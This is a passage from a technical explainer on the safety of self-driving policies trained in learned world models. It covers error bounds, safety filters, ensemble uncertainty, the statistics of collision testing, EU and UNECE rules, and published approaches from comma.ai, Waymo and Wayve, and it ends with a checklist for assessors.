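|P(H) − P(0)| ≤ H × e

DreamerAD's imagined rollouts have eight steps of half a second each, so H = 8. If e = 0.01, the imagined collision probability could be wrong by 8 percentage points. A policy that never crashes in imagined rollouts could then crash in 8% of real cases, which is 8,000 times the left-turn budget of 1 in 100,000. To keep the possible error within that budget, e would have to be at most 1.25 in a million.

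This worst-case bound assumes that any wrong detail, even the colour of a building, could turn a safe drive into a crash, so the real error is usually much smaller. But it shows that 99% accuracy per step guarantees almost nothing about rare collisions.

It is also hard to apply. If two predictions place the van at exact positions a millimetre apart, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, although the difference is harmless. The error also has to be small in the states that the trained policy reaches, and a low average error on human driving doesn't ensure this, because a policy that exploits the model's errors ends up in different states.

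### Shorter rollouts

The bound grows with the number of steps, so the easiest remedy is to stop each imagined rollout early and start the next from a recorded moment. Li and colleagues use 15-step rollouts in MetaDrive, as Think2Drive does in CARLA.

A short rollout can end before it is clear whether a car will brake in time. At ten decisions a second, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. The critic then has to estimate whether the car stops in time, so shortening the rollout moves some of the error into the critic.

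### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers can also penalise the policy for moving away from one that already drives reasonably well. DreamerAD adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to its training loss. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much this can change the chance of a collision in a given scene:

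change in collision probability ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

Even a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of 10 percentage points. To keep the change below 1 in 100,000, the divergence would have to stay below 2 in 10 billion, which would leave the policy practically unchanged.

Limiting the ratio of each path's probability to its probability under the reference policy would protect better against rare crashes. If that ratio never exceeds two, the collision probability in a given scene can at most double. DreamerAD limits this ratio, but only relative to the policy before the latest update, and small changes accumulate over thousands of updates. A designer could instead measure the ratio against the original policy and stop training when it gets too large. This only helps if the original policy's collision rate is known and acceptable.

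### What DreamerAD's path limits leave out

Yang and colleagues also limit which of 8,192 standard paths they use to train the reward model. Each must end within 10 metres lengthways and 5 metres sideways of the human driver's end point, and within 20 degrees of the driver's final heading. During policy training, DreamerAD favours standard paths close to the one the policy currently proposes.

These limits guard against hallucination, but they can also exclude the manoeuvres that prevent crashes. A human driver who holds 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds. A car that starts at the same speed but brakes steadily at *a* m/s² ends up ½ × *a* × 4² = 8*a* metres further back, so the 10-metre limit allows only gentle braking, of at most 1.25 m/s². An emergency stop takes only about 12 metres, so it ends more than 40 metres behind the human driver's position. By the same calculation, the limit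 excludes a full emergency stop whenever the human held a speed above about 9 km/h.

The sideways limit allows a lane change, but the heading limit removes swerves still under way after four seconds. Hard braking remains in the set where the human driver also braked hard, which may be why DreamerAD's published examples include cars that learned to stop behind stationary vehicles. But NAVSIM removed scenes with human near misses, so the data probably contains few emergency stops to copy.

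The restriction seems to help ordinary driving. DreamerAD's own sampling had an extended score of 87.7, compared with 87.0 for Flow-GRPO, a method that explores by adding randomness while the policy generates a path. A designer could keep this benefit and add one full-braking path to every scene, with labels computed from the recorded traffic. The world model's accuracy on those paths would need a separate test.

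### Charging for uncertainty

A developer can penalize unfamiliar paths instead of excluding them. The usual method is to train an ensemble of world models, each with different random starting values. Their predictions should be similar where data is plentiful but often differ where it is scarce, and training adds that difference to the penalty.

A driving system called SAGE, short for self-aware guided exploration, combines predicted cost with uncertainty. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call the result "fear":

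fear = β × predicted probability of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. During training, SAGE uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep average fear below a limit. During practice drives, an expert takes over whenever fear exceeds a threshold, and the policy learns from what the expert did. The threshold falls when the world model's latest predictions were wrong, so the expert takes over sooner in situations the world model predicts poorly.

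A limit on fear is harder to interpret than a limit on collisions. Two policies with the same average fear can have very different collision rates if one drives in familiar but dangerous traffic and the other on empty, unfamiliar roads.

SAGE's uncertainty term also doesn't measure disagreement. Each model predicts an average and a standard deviation, and the published formula averages the standard deviations. The total variance of an ensemble has two parts:

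total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' averages

The variance of the models' average predictions measures how much they disagree, so it is the better measure for a developer who wants to detect missing knowledge. If one model predicts a gap of 5 metres and another predicts 15, each give or take 10 centimetres, they disagree by 10 metres, but SAGE's uncertainty stays low. If both predict 10 metres, give or take 3, they agree, but SAGE's uncertainty is high.

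Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in simulated scenes built from Waymo recordings, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. In the adversarial version, other vehicles are made to drive dangerously, such as by cutting in suddenly. The table shows collision rates on the test scenes, averaged over five training runs. FNI-RL is an earlier method that also trains with a predicted danger signal.

| Policy | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
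|---|---|---|
| SAC, without a world model | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The improvement is large, but the uncertainty term may account for little of it. SAGE also learned from expert takeovers, and no test removes only the uncertainty term. The shared reward subtracts one point for a collision, which is about the reward for driving one metre, if distance is measured in metres. SAGE replaces this with a much larger penalty when it estimates the value of an unsafe action. If SAC was trained on the published reward alone, its training penalised collisions far less. A policy that collides in 8.8% of short scenes in normal traffic is also far from ready for the road.

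The physical tests used a small robot vehicle indoors, at less than 2 km/h. SAGE completed all 80 runs in four obstacle courses, while a conventional planner completed 58. With no failures in 80 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 4%.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Averaging an ensemble can hide a warning from one of its members. LAMBDA, the method that SafeDreamer later improved on, instead draws several plausible world models from a probability distribution over the model's parameters. It estimates the policy's cost in each and constrains the highest:

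pessimistic cost = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

In the left-turn example, the true collision rate for the tight gap is 10 per 100,000 attempts. Suppose five models predict rates of 1, 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Their average is 4.1, so a policy that uses the average and has a budget of 1 collision per 100,000 turns could take the gap in 24% of turns, but its real collision rate would be 2.4 per 100,000 turns. A pessimistic policy, which uses the highest prediction, takes the gap in 10% of turns and meets the budget. Pessimism works only if at least one model is close to the truth. If all five had predicted 2, even the pessimistic policy would have five times as many collisions as the budget allows, as it did with 20% recall.

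LAMBDA uses pessimistic estimates of cost and optimistic estimates of reward, and the optimism encourages the policy to explore. That makes sense in a simulator, where exploration produces new data. With a fixed dataset, a designer should estimate both cautiously, because optimistic reward estimates encourage the policy to exploit model errors that no new data will correct.

Uncertainty can also set a limit on where the policy may go. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter inside an ensemble of models and ends an imagined rollout when it reaches either a failure or a state where the ensemble is too uncertain. The filtered policy then collects new data, which expands the region where the ensemble is certain and lets the next filter be less restrictive. In two simulated tasks unrelated to driving, balancing a pole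 on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude. Eisele and colleagues note that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate within the region treated as certain.

### Latent safety filters

A policy may still propose a dangerous action after all this, so a developer can add a run-time safety filter that checks each action before the car carries it out. A latent safety filter does this inside the world model's latent state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build one as follows:

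1. They train a world model on recorded observations and actions.
2. They train a classifier that gives each latent state a safety margin, positive for safe states and negative for failures.
3. Starting from recorded moments, they generate imagined rollouts of up to 25 steps. From these, one network learns a safety value and another learns a fallback policy that keeps this value as high as possible.
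4. At run time, the world model predicts the next state for the proposed action. If its safety value is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The safety value V of a latent state z satisfies:

V(z) = min(margin(z), the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve)

V is therefore the lowest margin the car will reach if it takes the safest actions from now on. A car 10 metres behind the van at 50 km/h has a positive margin because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 12 metres to stop. If both sides of the road are blocked, a crash is unavoidable and V is negative, so a filter based only on the current margin would react too late.

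When the next state is uncertain, the method averages V over the possible outcomes, so a rare crash can have little effect on the result. If 99% of the predicted futures have a value of 0.5 and 1% have −1, the average is 0.485. That is above the threshold of 0.3 or 0.4 that Nakamura and colleagues used in their robot experiments, so the method would allow the action despite a 1% risk of failure. They mention that the worst of several sampled outcomes could replace the average, which would be better for a car.

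The only vehicle in the tests is a simulated Dubins car, which can steer but always moves at 1 m/s, and it has to avoid one round obstacle. The filter missed about 1.4% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would always succeed.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm compared the latent safety filter with a filter based on expected cost, the quantity that a safety constraint limits. The arm had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours. It failed in 36% of 50 runs without a filter and 20% with the latent safety filter. The cost-based filter reduced failures to 28% at one threshold and 22% at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold 70% of runs ended in neither success nor failure.

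### Filtering unfamiliar scenes

A latent safety filter is only as good as the world model it learned from. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a Dubins car and a hazard that the training data doesn't cover. When the simulated car drives into the hazard, the world model predicts that it jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map, so the filter learns that driving into the hazard is safe.

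Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures how much its members disagree. In simplified form, the measure is:

disagreement = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Subtracting the average removes the randomness that every member expects, which SAGE's formula leaves in. UNISafe then treats excessive disagreement as a failure:

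new margin = min(old margin, κ × (threshold − disagreement))

Here κ is a positive scaling factor. Because the safety value uses the new margin, the filter steers away from unfamiliar states before reaching them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to set limits with a known error rate. For each held-out drive, Seo and colleagues find the disagreement level that only a chosen share of steps exceeds. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of drives has a higher level. This limits false alarms on new drives that resemble the training data. The held-out data contains no unfamiliar hazards, so it can't be used to estimate how many of them the filter detects.

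In a Dubins car test with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising its threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%.

In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions, the robot arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and 8% of its runs ended unfinished. That override rate would be too high for a car, especially if the fallback policy often brakes in moving traffic.

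### Widening the margin after an error

Disagreement can stay low while every prediction is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore compare the world model's predictions with what the sensors show next. At each step, their filter calculates the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation. It then looks for the lowest safety value within a certain radius of the next prediction:

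pessimistic V = min V(z) over all z within the radius

Cao and Bansal adjust the radius with the aim that 20% of errors exceed it. After an error outside the radius, the target share falls by 4 percentage points, so the next radius is larger because it comes from a higher percentile of past errors. After an error inside the radius, the target share rises by 1 point. These adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A maximum radius, set from held-out drives, stops the filter from considering physically impossible states.

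In a Dubins car test, part of the map was slippery and made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The observed errors rose sharply there, the radius grew, and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time. The UNISafe ensemble was no more uncertain in the slippery zone than outside it, and its score stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. This is the clearest evidence that an ensemble's members can agree and still be wrong, though it comes from a single simple scenario.

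The other tests used robot arms. In 480 hardware runs, a robot swung a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. But in simulation, when the developers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter. It also left many more runs unfinished. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, roughly twice as long as the others.

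The method comes with a coverage guarantee, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee of safety. With the settings from the simulated arm, for a new drive similar to the held-out ones:

share of steps with an error outside the radius ≤ 30% + 17 ÷ number of steps, with 95% probability

The real state can lie outside the region that the filter checks in up to 47% of the first 100 steps and 31.7% of the first 1,000, and those steps may include the most dangerous moments. The guarantee doesn't limit collisions, because it can hold even if the safety value is wrong inside the radius or the fallback policy fails. It also assumes that the new drive resembles the held-out ones, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes and the robot takes recovery actions that those drives don't contain.

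For a car, the bigger limitation is that the filter gets a warning only if prediction errors appear before the danger does. A slippery road causes errors at every step, which warn the filter. Optimistic bias may give no warning, because the model can predict the approach to the van perfectly and be wrong only about the last half-second, when it predicts that the van will disappear. The observed errors therefore stay small until it is too late to brake.

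### Scoring actions while driving

A world model can also help choose actions at run time instead of only vetoing them. *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control* (2026) scores candidate actions by their predicted consequences while the car is driving. It starts from the latest observation each time, and developers can improve the world model without retraining a policy.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate paths still exploits the world model's errors. In the van scene, a planner that did this with the same 64 paths would choose a crash about two-thirds of the time, just as training would favour one. Considering more candidates raises the chance of finding a good path, but also the chance of including a crash that the model misses. Designers should therefore measure how often the chosen path crashes, because the model's recall of crashes across all candidates will look much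 better.

The same reasoning applies to filters. If a policy proposes a fatal action in 1 of every 10,000 turns and an independent filter stops 90% of these actions, the collision rate falls to 1 in 100,000. But if the policy trained in the filter's own world model, the remaining dangerous actions are largely those the model predicts are safe, so the filter lets most of them through. The filter would still be useful against sudden sensor faults or a policy that has not finished training, but it can't be counted as a separate layer of protection.

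Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, rely less on learned behaviour by using a simple, trusted backup controller that isn't learned. A learned model predicts whether this controller could still bring the system back to a known safe region after a proposed action, and estimates the uncertainty of that recovery. The backup controller takes over unless the predicted probability of recovery is high enough.

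This allows a proof about whole drives, but the risk allowed at each step must be very small because the risks add up, much as the prediction errors do in the bound above. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps, so keeping the total risk below 1 in 100,000 limits each step to a risk of about 3 in 10 billion. The method also needs a region where the backup controller can stay safe indefinitely. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole, where such a region exists. Stopping is the obvious backup for a car, but a car stopped in a motorway lane isn't safe for long.

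### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Ensembles miss some errors because disagreement measures only part of the error. For a predicted quantity such as the distance to the van, the average squared error of the ensemble's members is:

squared error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions

Disagreement between the members estimates the variance, but the first term, the bias they share, can't be detected from their predictions. Starting the members from different random values makes them differ where the data allows several answers. Safe recordings leave too little room for them to differ because the car's path is clear in every recording, so all the members can predict that the van disappears.

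Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation can still produce a wrong prediction. Their ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

A designer can test for this weakness using the held-out crashes from the earlier protocol that the world model misses. The designer first sets the disagreement threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary driving, then applies it to those crashes. If it flags only about 1% of them too, disagreement gives no useful warning, and neither a higher cost weight nor a stricter filter will fix that. If it flags most of them, adding disagreement to the cost is worthwhile. None of the driving results above includes this test.

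Training each member of the ensemble on a different source of crashes, such as edited recordings or simulator crashes, should make their errors less alike. The car also needs a check that doesn't depend on the world model. An emergency brake that uses the measured distance to the van and the closing speed can stop the car even when every model in the ensemble predicts an empty road, as long as the sensors detect the van.

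## Evidence needed before the policy drives on public roads

An emergency brake or a safety filter prevents some crashes, but an assessor still needs to know how many will remain. Only real driving can measure that directly, and measuring rare events takes an enormous amount of it. Driving imagined by the world model can replace some of the real driving, but very little when the assessor is counting collisions.

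### How many clean turns are enough

Suppose a policy has a collision in a share p of its left turns, and the turns are independent. The probability of n turns in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a policy meets the budget of 1 collision in 100,000 turns, a tester needs about 300,000 turns without a collision. Twenty test cars that each make 100 left turns a day would take 150 days. One collision during the test raises the total to about 474,000 turns, and two raise it to about 630,000.

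A safe policy can easily fail this test. If its true collision rate is 1 in 200,000 turns, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 turns without a collision. Even a policy whose collision rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one collision. Developers may be tempted to call the collision a fluke and restart the count, but if they keep restarting until they get a clean run, the bound is no longer valid.

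The test turns also have to resemble those the policy will make after release. Turns made at one junction on dry afternoons provide far less evidence than the same number of representative turns, because they can't reveal a blind spot that causes crashes only in rain.

Testing the risky situations separately can save a lot of driving. If the policy takes a tight gap in 10% of turns and waiting is safe, 30,000 clean turns through tight gaps put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk in a tight gap, and therefore 1 in 100,000 on the overall risk per turn. But this works only if the tester knows which turns carry the risk, and nobody should create tight gaps deliberately in public traffic.

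### The mileage argument

*Driving to safety*, the classic study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) at RAND, a US research institute, concluded that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

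The lower end of that range follows from the formula above. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate, a developer needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that a policy does no worse. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *new testing methods urged for self driving cars*. This is clearly right for fatal crashes, because a policy that drove 10 million miles without one could still have a rate 30 times that of human drivers.

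By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). Even if they had had no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the assumed human rate. Waymo also changed its software during that period, as its recalls show, so the same policy didn't drive all those miles.

The argument is much weaker for common events. To show a rate below one collision per 500,000 km, a developer needs 1.5 million kilometres without a collision, which a fleet of 100 cars could drive in a few months. Minor collisions and near misses can therefore provide useful evidence early, while evidence on deaths takes years to collect.

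### What a software update does to the count

Strictly speaking, updating the policy resets the count to zero, because the bound applies only to the policy as it was before the update. This matters especially for policies trained in a world model, because a small change in the collision penalty or in the model's recall can reverse their behaviour, as in the left-turn example.

In practice, an assessor rarely starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, a researcher describes how their group revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with this in mind, asking how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had. Strong claims remained hard to prove, and the final confidence depended heavily on the initial confidence.

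How much a collision-free road test should reassure an assessor depends on how likely they thought a fault was beforehand. Suppose the policy collides on 1 in a million turns, or on 1 in 10,000 if it has a fault that makes it take every tight gap. The test cars then make 30,000 turns without a collision. An assessor who gave the fault a 10% chance before the test should now give it about 0.6%, while one who started at 50% should still give it about 5%.

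After an update, the assessor has to estimate the chance that retraining introduced such a fault. If the estimate is 10%, only clean turns by the new version can reduce it, no matter how many the old version completed.

A developer can still reuse part of the old version's driving record by running the new version on the stored sensor data. The recorded outcome of a turn still applies if the new version chooses the same actions throughout that turn. If the new version acts differently in 5% of turns, only those turns need new evidence, but they may contain nearly all the new risk.

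### Combining real and imagined runs

Imagined driving can make each real run more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, an established statistical method. The tester drives n real runs and reproduces each one in the simulator, then runs k further scenes in the simulator only. With F for a real result and G for a simulated one, the estimate of real performance is:

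estimate = average of (F − β × G) over the paired runs + β × average of G over the simulator-only runs

Suppose β is 1 and the tester counts near misses. In 1,000 paired turns, 2.0% of the real turns and 1.2% of the imagined ones contain a near miss. In another 100,000 imagined turns, the share is 1.5%. The estimate is 2.0 − 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.3%. The world model predicts too few near misses, but the paired turns correct for this, so it doesn't bias the estimate. The extra imagined turns show only that the 1,000 real turns were easier than usual.

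With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)) × variance of F ÷ n

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired runs. The saving can never exceed ρ², and the tester gets close to that limit only with many more simulated runs than real ones:

| Correlation | As many extra simulated runs as real ones | Ten times as many | Unlimited |
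|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 74% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 25% |
| 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives. Their simulator reconstructs recorded scenes and can show them from a slightly different position. At intersections they had 138 paired runs and 781 simulator-only runs. The variance of the average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 82.9%, so the 138 real runs did the work of 807. On curved roads, with 75 paired runs, it fell by 69.5%. For distance from the lane centre, the reductions were 81.7% and 74.3%. (The variances printed for the last figure imply 92%, which is more than the formula allows with that many simulated runs, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

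These savings are large, but both measures are averages of ordinary driving, and the correlations were above 0.9. The simulator also started from recordings of the same drives. A world model that has to generate other drivers' reactions would probably match the real runs less closely.

Results for near misses were weaker. In a separate test on the nuPlan dataset, Luo and colleagues used simpler runs with non-reactive traffic to predict results with reactive traffic. At intersections, the two kinds of run had a correlation of 0.43 for the share of runs with a time to collision below one second. With their 565 paired runs and 1,320 extra non-reactive runs, the formula gives a saving of about 13%. They increased the saving by training a small network to predict the reactive result from all the non-reactive ones.

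Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot, for which simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so simulation reduced the variance by just 0.3%. A learned mapping raised the correlation to 0.62, and they claim that matching the resulting precision would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests. That figure leaves out the real runs used to learn the mapping. The variance actually fell by about 6%, equivalent to adding about a dozen runs to the original 200.

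The correlation in the formula has to come from individual runs, so a tester can't use Xiaomi's, which compares average scores for whole policies.

### Why the saving disappears for collisions

In the earlier example of a million clips, the world model had 60% recall and a 1% false collision rate, and 1 clip in 10,000 contained a real collision. The correlation between predicted and real collisions is therefore only 0.059. Unlimited imagined driving would reduce the variance of the estimated collision rate by 0.35%, so a million real clips would give the same precision as 1,003,500 real clips without imagined driving.

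For rare collisions, the greatest possible saving is approximately:

ρ² ≈ collision rate × (recall − false collision rate)² ÷ (collision rate × recall + false collision rate)

If the model never predicts a false collision, the share of real tests saved equals the recall, so 60% recall saves 60% of them. But with a false collision rate of 1%, even perfect recall saves less than 1%. Saving 50% with 60% recall requires a false collision rate of about 1 in 80,000. Developers who want to replace real tests should therefore reduce false collisions first, even though missed collisions do more damage in training.

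A second problem arises when no real run ends in a collision. The method estimates β and the remaining uncertainty from how real and simulated results vary together, so when the real results don't vary at all, it wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. The tester then has to fall back on the 3 ÷ n bound. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and not the rare, severe outcomes that matter most for safety. The method also assumes that all runs come from the same mix of situations as real driving, but developers tend to collect interesting scenes.

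Imagined driving is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. If a rollout ends in a crash, a test team can recreate the situation on a closed course and see whether the policy really crashes. One confirmed failure is enough to delay a release, no matter how often the world model predicts false collisions.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers seeking EU approval for fully automated vehicles to show that their system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher overall level of risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Because this definition concerns overall risk, a system could meet it and still be dangerous at a few junctions, as could a policy that meets an average collision budget.

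The manufacturer's evidence has to cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and component failures. Approval authorities also assess the credibility of virtual toolchains, the simulation software that produces some of the test results. The regulation defines an automated driving system as any hardware and software that can do the whole driving task, and none of its 35 definitions mentions machine learning, so a policy trained in a world model falls under the same rules as any other.

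If the world model's rollouts supply test results, the model is part of the virtual toolchain and has to be credible. If the developer used it only for training, the criteria for test results don't obviously apply to it, although the policy may have learned its errors. An assessor can still ask about the model in that case, because the application form has an entry for how the system's driving logic is determined.

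*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends these rules, mainly for automated parking. Its changes to the existing assessment annex don't concern virtual testing. Until now, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year, and the amendment prepares for lifting this limit for parking systems. These systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anything that crosses or blocks their path in the direction of driving. This requirement is much stricter than a limit on average collisions, but it is practical because a car can brake to a stop from 30 km/h in under 5 metres.

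A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After its release, manufacturers must monitor and report on its performance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the expected effective date as about a month after adoption.

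The package consists of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which suit countries with different approval systems. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone is not enough. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair explained that both texts rely more on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on fixed tests with pass marks. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) is meant to provide the detail on judging simulations. It covers frameworks for simulation credibility, and the drafters planned a revised version for September 2026.

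Cars with a supervising driver come under separate rules. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, but the driver remains responsible throughout.

Three industry standards also bear on the safety case. UL 4600 describes how to build one for an autonomous product. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by optimistic bias. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. None sets a minimum collision recall for a learned simulator, so the developer has to propose a figure and defend it.

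Developers have to do more to show that a learned world model is credible than they would for a hand-built simulator. Engineers can inspect a hand-built simulator's equations for braking distance, and those equations stay the same when the policy changes. A world model's accuracy can change with the policy, so the developer has to show that the model is still credible after each policy update.

### What companies have published

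The US company comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, says it trained a policy in a learned simulator and then shipped it to drivers. In its release post, *openpilot 0.11*, the company claims that this is the first robotics agent in real-world use to be "fully trained in a learned simulation". An unofficial account by kvynlim, *comma.ai openpilot*, gives the release date as 17 March 2026.

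The world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It generates video in response to the policy's actions and outputs the action the car should take next, which the policy learns to copy. This is imitation learning, but the policy trains on its own mistakes as well as on examples of good driving. The published description includes no safety reward or cost function.

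In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025), the world model sees during training where the recorded car was a little later, so it can plan a way back when the policy has drifted off course. A worrying side effect, noted in one of the paper's captions, is that the generated video can turn a traffic light green to fit the recorded future. If the human driver later crossed on green, the light may change for the policy too, even if the policy arrives early. An assessor should therefore ask for tests at red lights that stay red.

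The company also argues that a policy won't learn to exploit the simulator's errors as long as it is smaller than the simulator. Its earlier policies had exploited image errors in a hand-coded simulator. Size seems a weak safeguard, because even a small network can learn a rule like "drive on when the van is white". Training the policy to copy the suggested actions probably protects better, since the policy then earns no reward for finding a crash that the model misses.

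As evidence, comma.ai shows that the policy settles at a sensible highway speed and recovers after being pushed a metre off course. Users of the test version also chose the fully learned driving mode more often than before. The company gives no crash figures. According to the unofficial account, openpilot users have driven more than 300 million miles in total, but mostly with earlier versions. The drivers were also supervising, so a mile without a crash may be due to the driver and not the policy.

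Waymo's February 2026 account of the Waymo World Model gives less detail about training. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and laser distance measurements. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout, other road users and the car's own route. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the driving system trains on these scenes. Waymo writes of "mastering" situations in virtual worlds and of a more rigorous safety benchmark, which suggests that it uses the model for both training and testing. Waymo mentions neither reinforcement learning nor imitation, and it publishes no comparison between simulated and real outcomes.

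Waymo wants to simulate whether its car could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded. This use needs particular scrutiny because the answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, and realistic images don't show that the model predicts this correctly. A model that is too optimistic about the other driver's reaction would encourage the car to yield less.

Waymo's examples also include a scene of a flooded street, posted about ten weeks before the flood accident that led to its recall. Waymo has not said publicly whether it had tested the car in such scenes.

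The British developer Wayve presents GAIA, its series of video world models, as a source of scenes for training and testing. A company can test a policy on generated scenes without having trained it inside the model, so an assessor should ask about training and testing separately.

### A checklist for the assessor

Most developers will need to use safety drivers for a period to collect enough real driving. This makes collisions harder to count, because nobody knows for certain whether a takeover prevented one. The cautious approach is to count every takeover as a collision unless a replay with reactive traffic clearly shows that none would have occurred.

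Monitoring after release provides evidence much faster, but the public is exposed to the risk. If 1,500 cars each make 20 left turns a day, they complete 300,000 turns in ten days. At the budgeted rate of one collision per 100,000 turns, they would have about two collisions a week.

The items below start with those whose absence should stop deployment altogether, even with a safety driver.

| Evidence to ask for | If it is missing |
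|---|---|
| A ranked list of violations, with an acceptable rate for each and a working way to detect it | Stop. No test has a pass mark without it. |
| An emergency brake or similar check that doesn't use the world model, tested on crashes the model misses | Stop. One error could defeat both the policy and its protection. |
| Closed-course results for the exact version to be released, including hard braking and swerves | Stop. The policy may never have learned the manoeuvres that prevent crashes. |
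| Monitoring that detects violations, and someone with the authority to withdraw the fleet | Stop. A fault could repeat across every car. |
| Enough clean real driving for the claimed collision rate, with all collisions and takeovers counted | Keep the safety driver. |
| Results in reactive traffic, under scoring rules that played no part in training | Keep the safety driver. The policy may have learned only the benchmark. |
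| A rule for which software changes reset the count | Keep the safety driver after each update until the new version has its own record. |
| Collision recall and false collision rate for each violation, measured again after the last policy update | Disregard safety claims based on imagined driving. |
| The correlation between real and imagined results, run by run | Give no credit for imagined miles. Real evidence can still be sufficient. |
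| The penalty per collision, or the final Lagrange multiplier | Ask for it. Strong real results can outweigh its absence, but it shows what risk the training accepted. |
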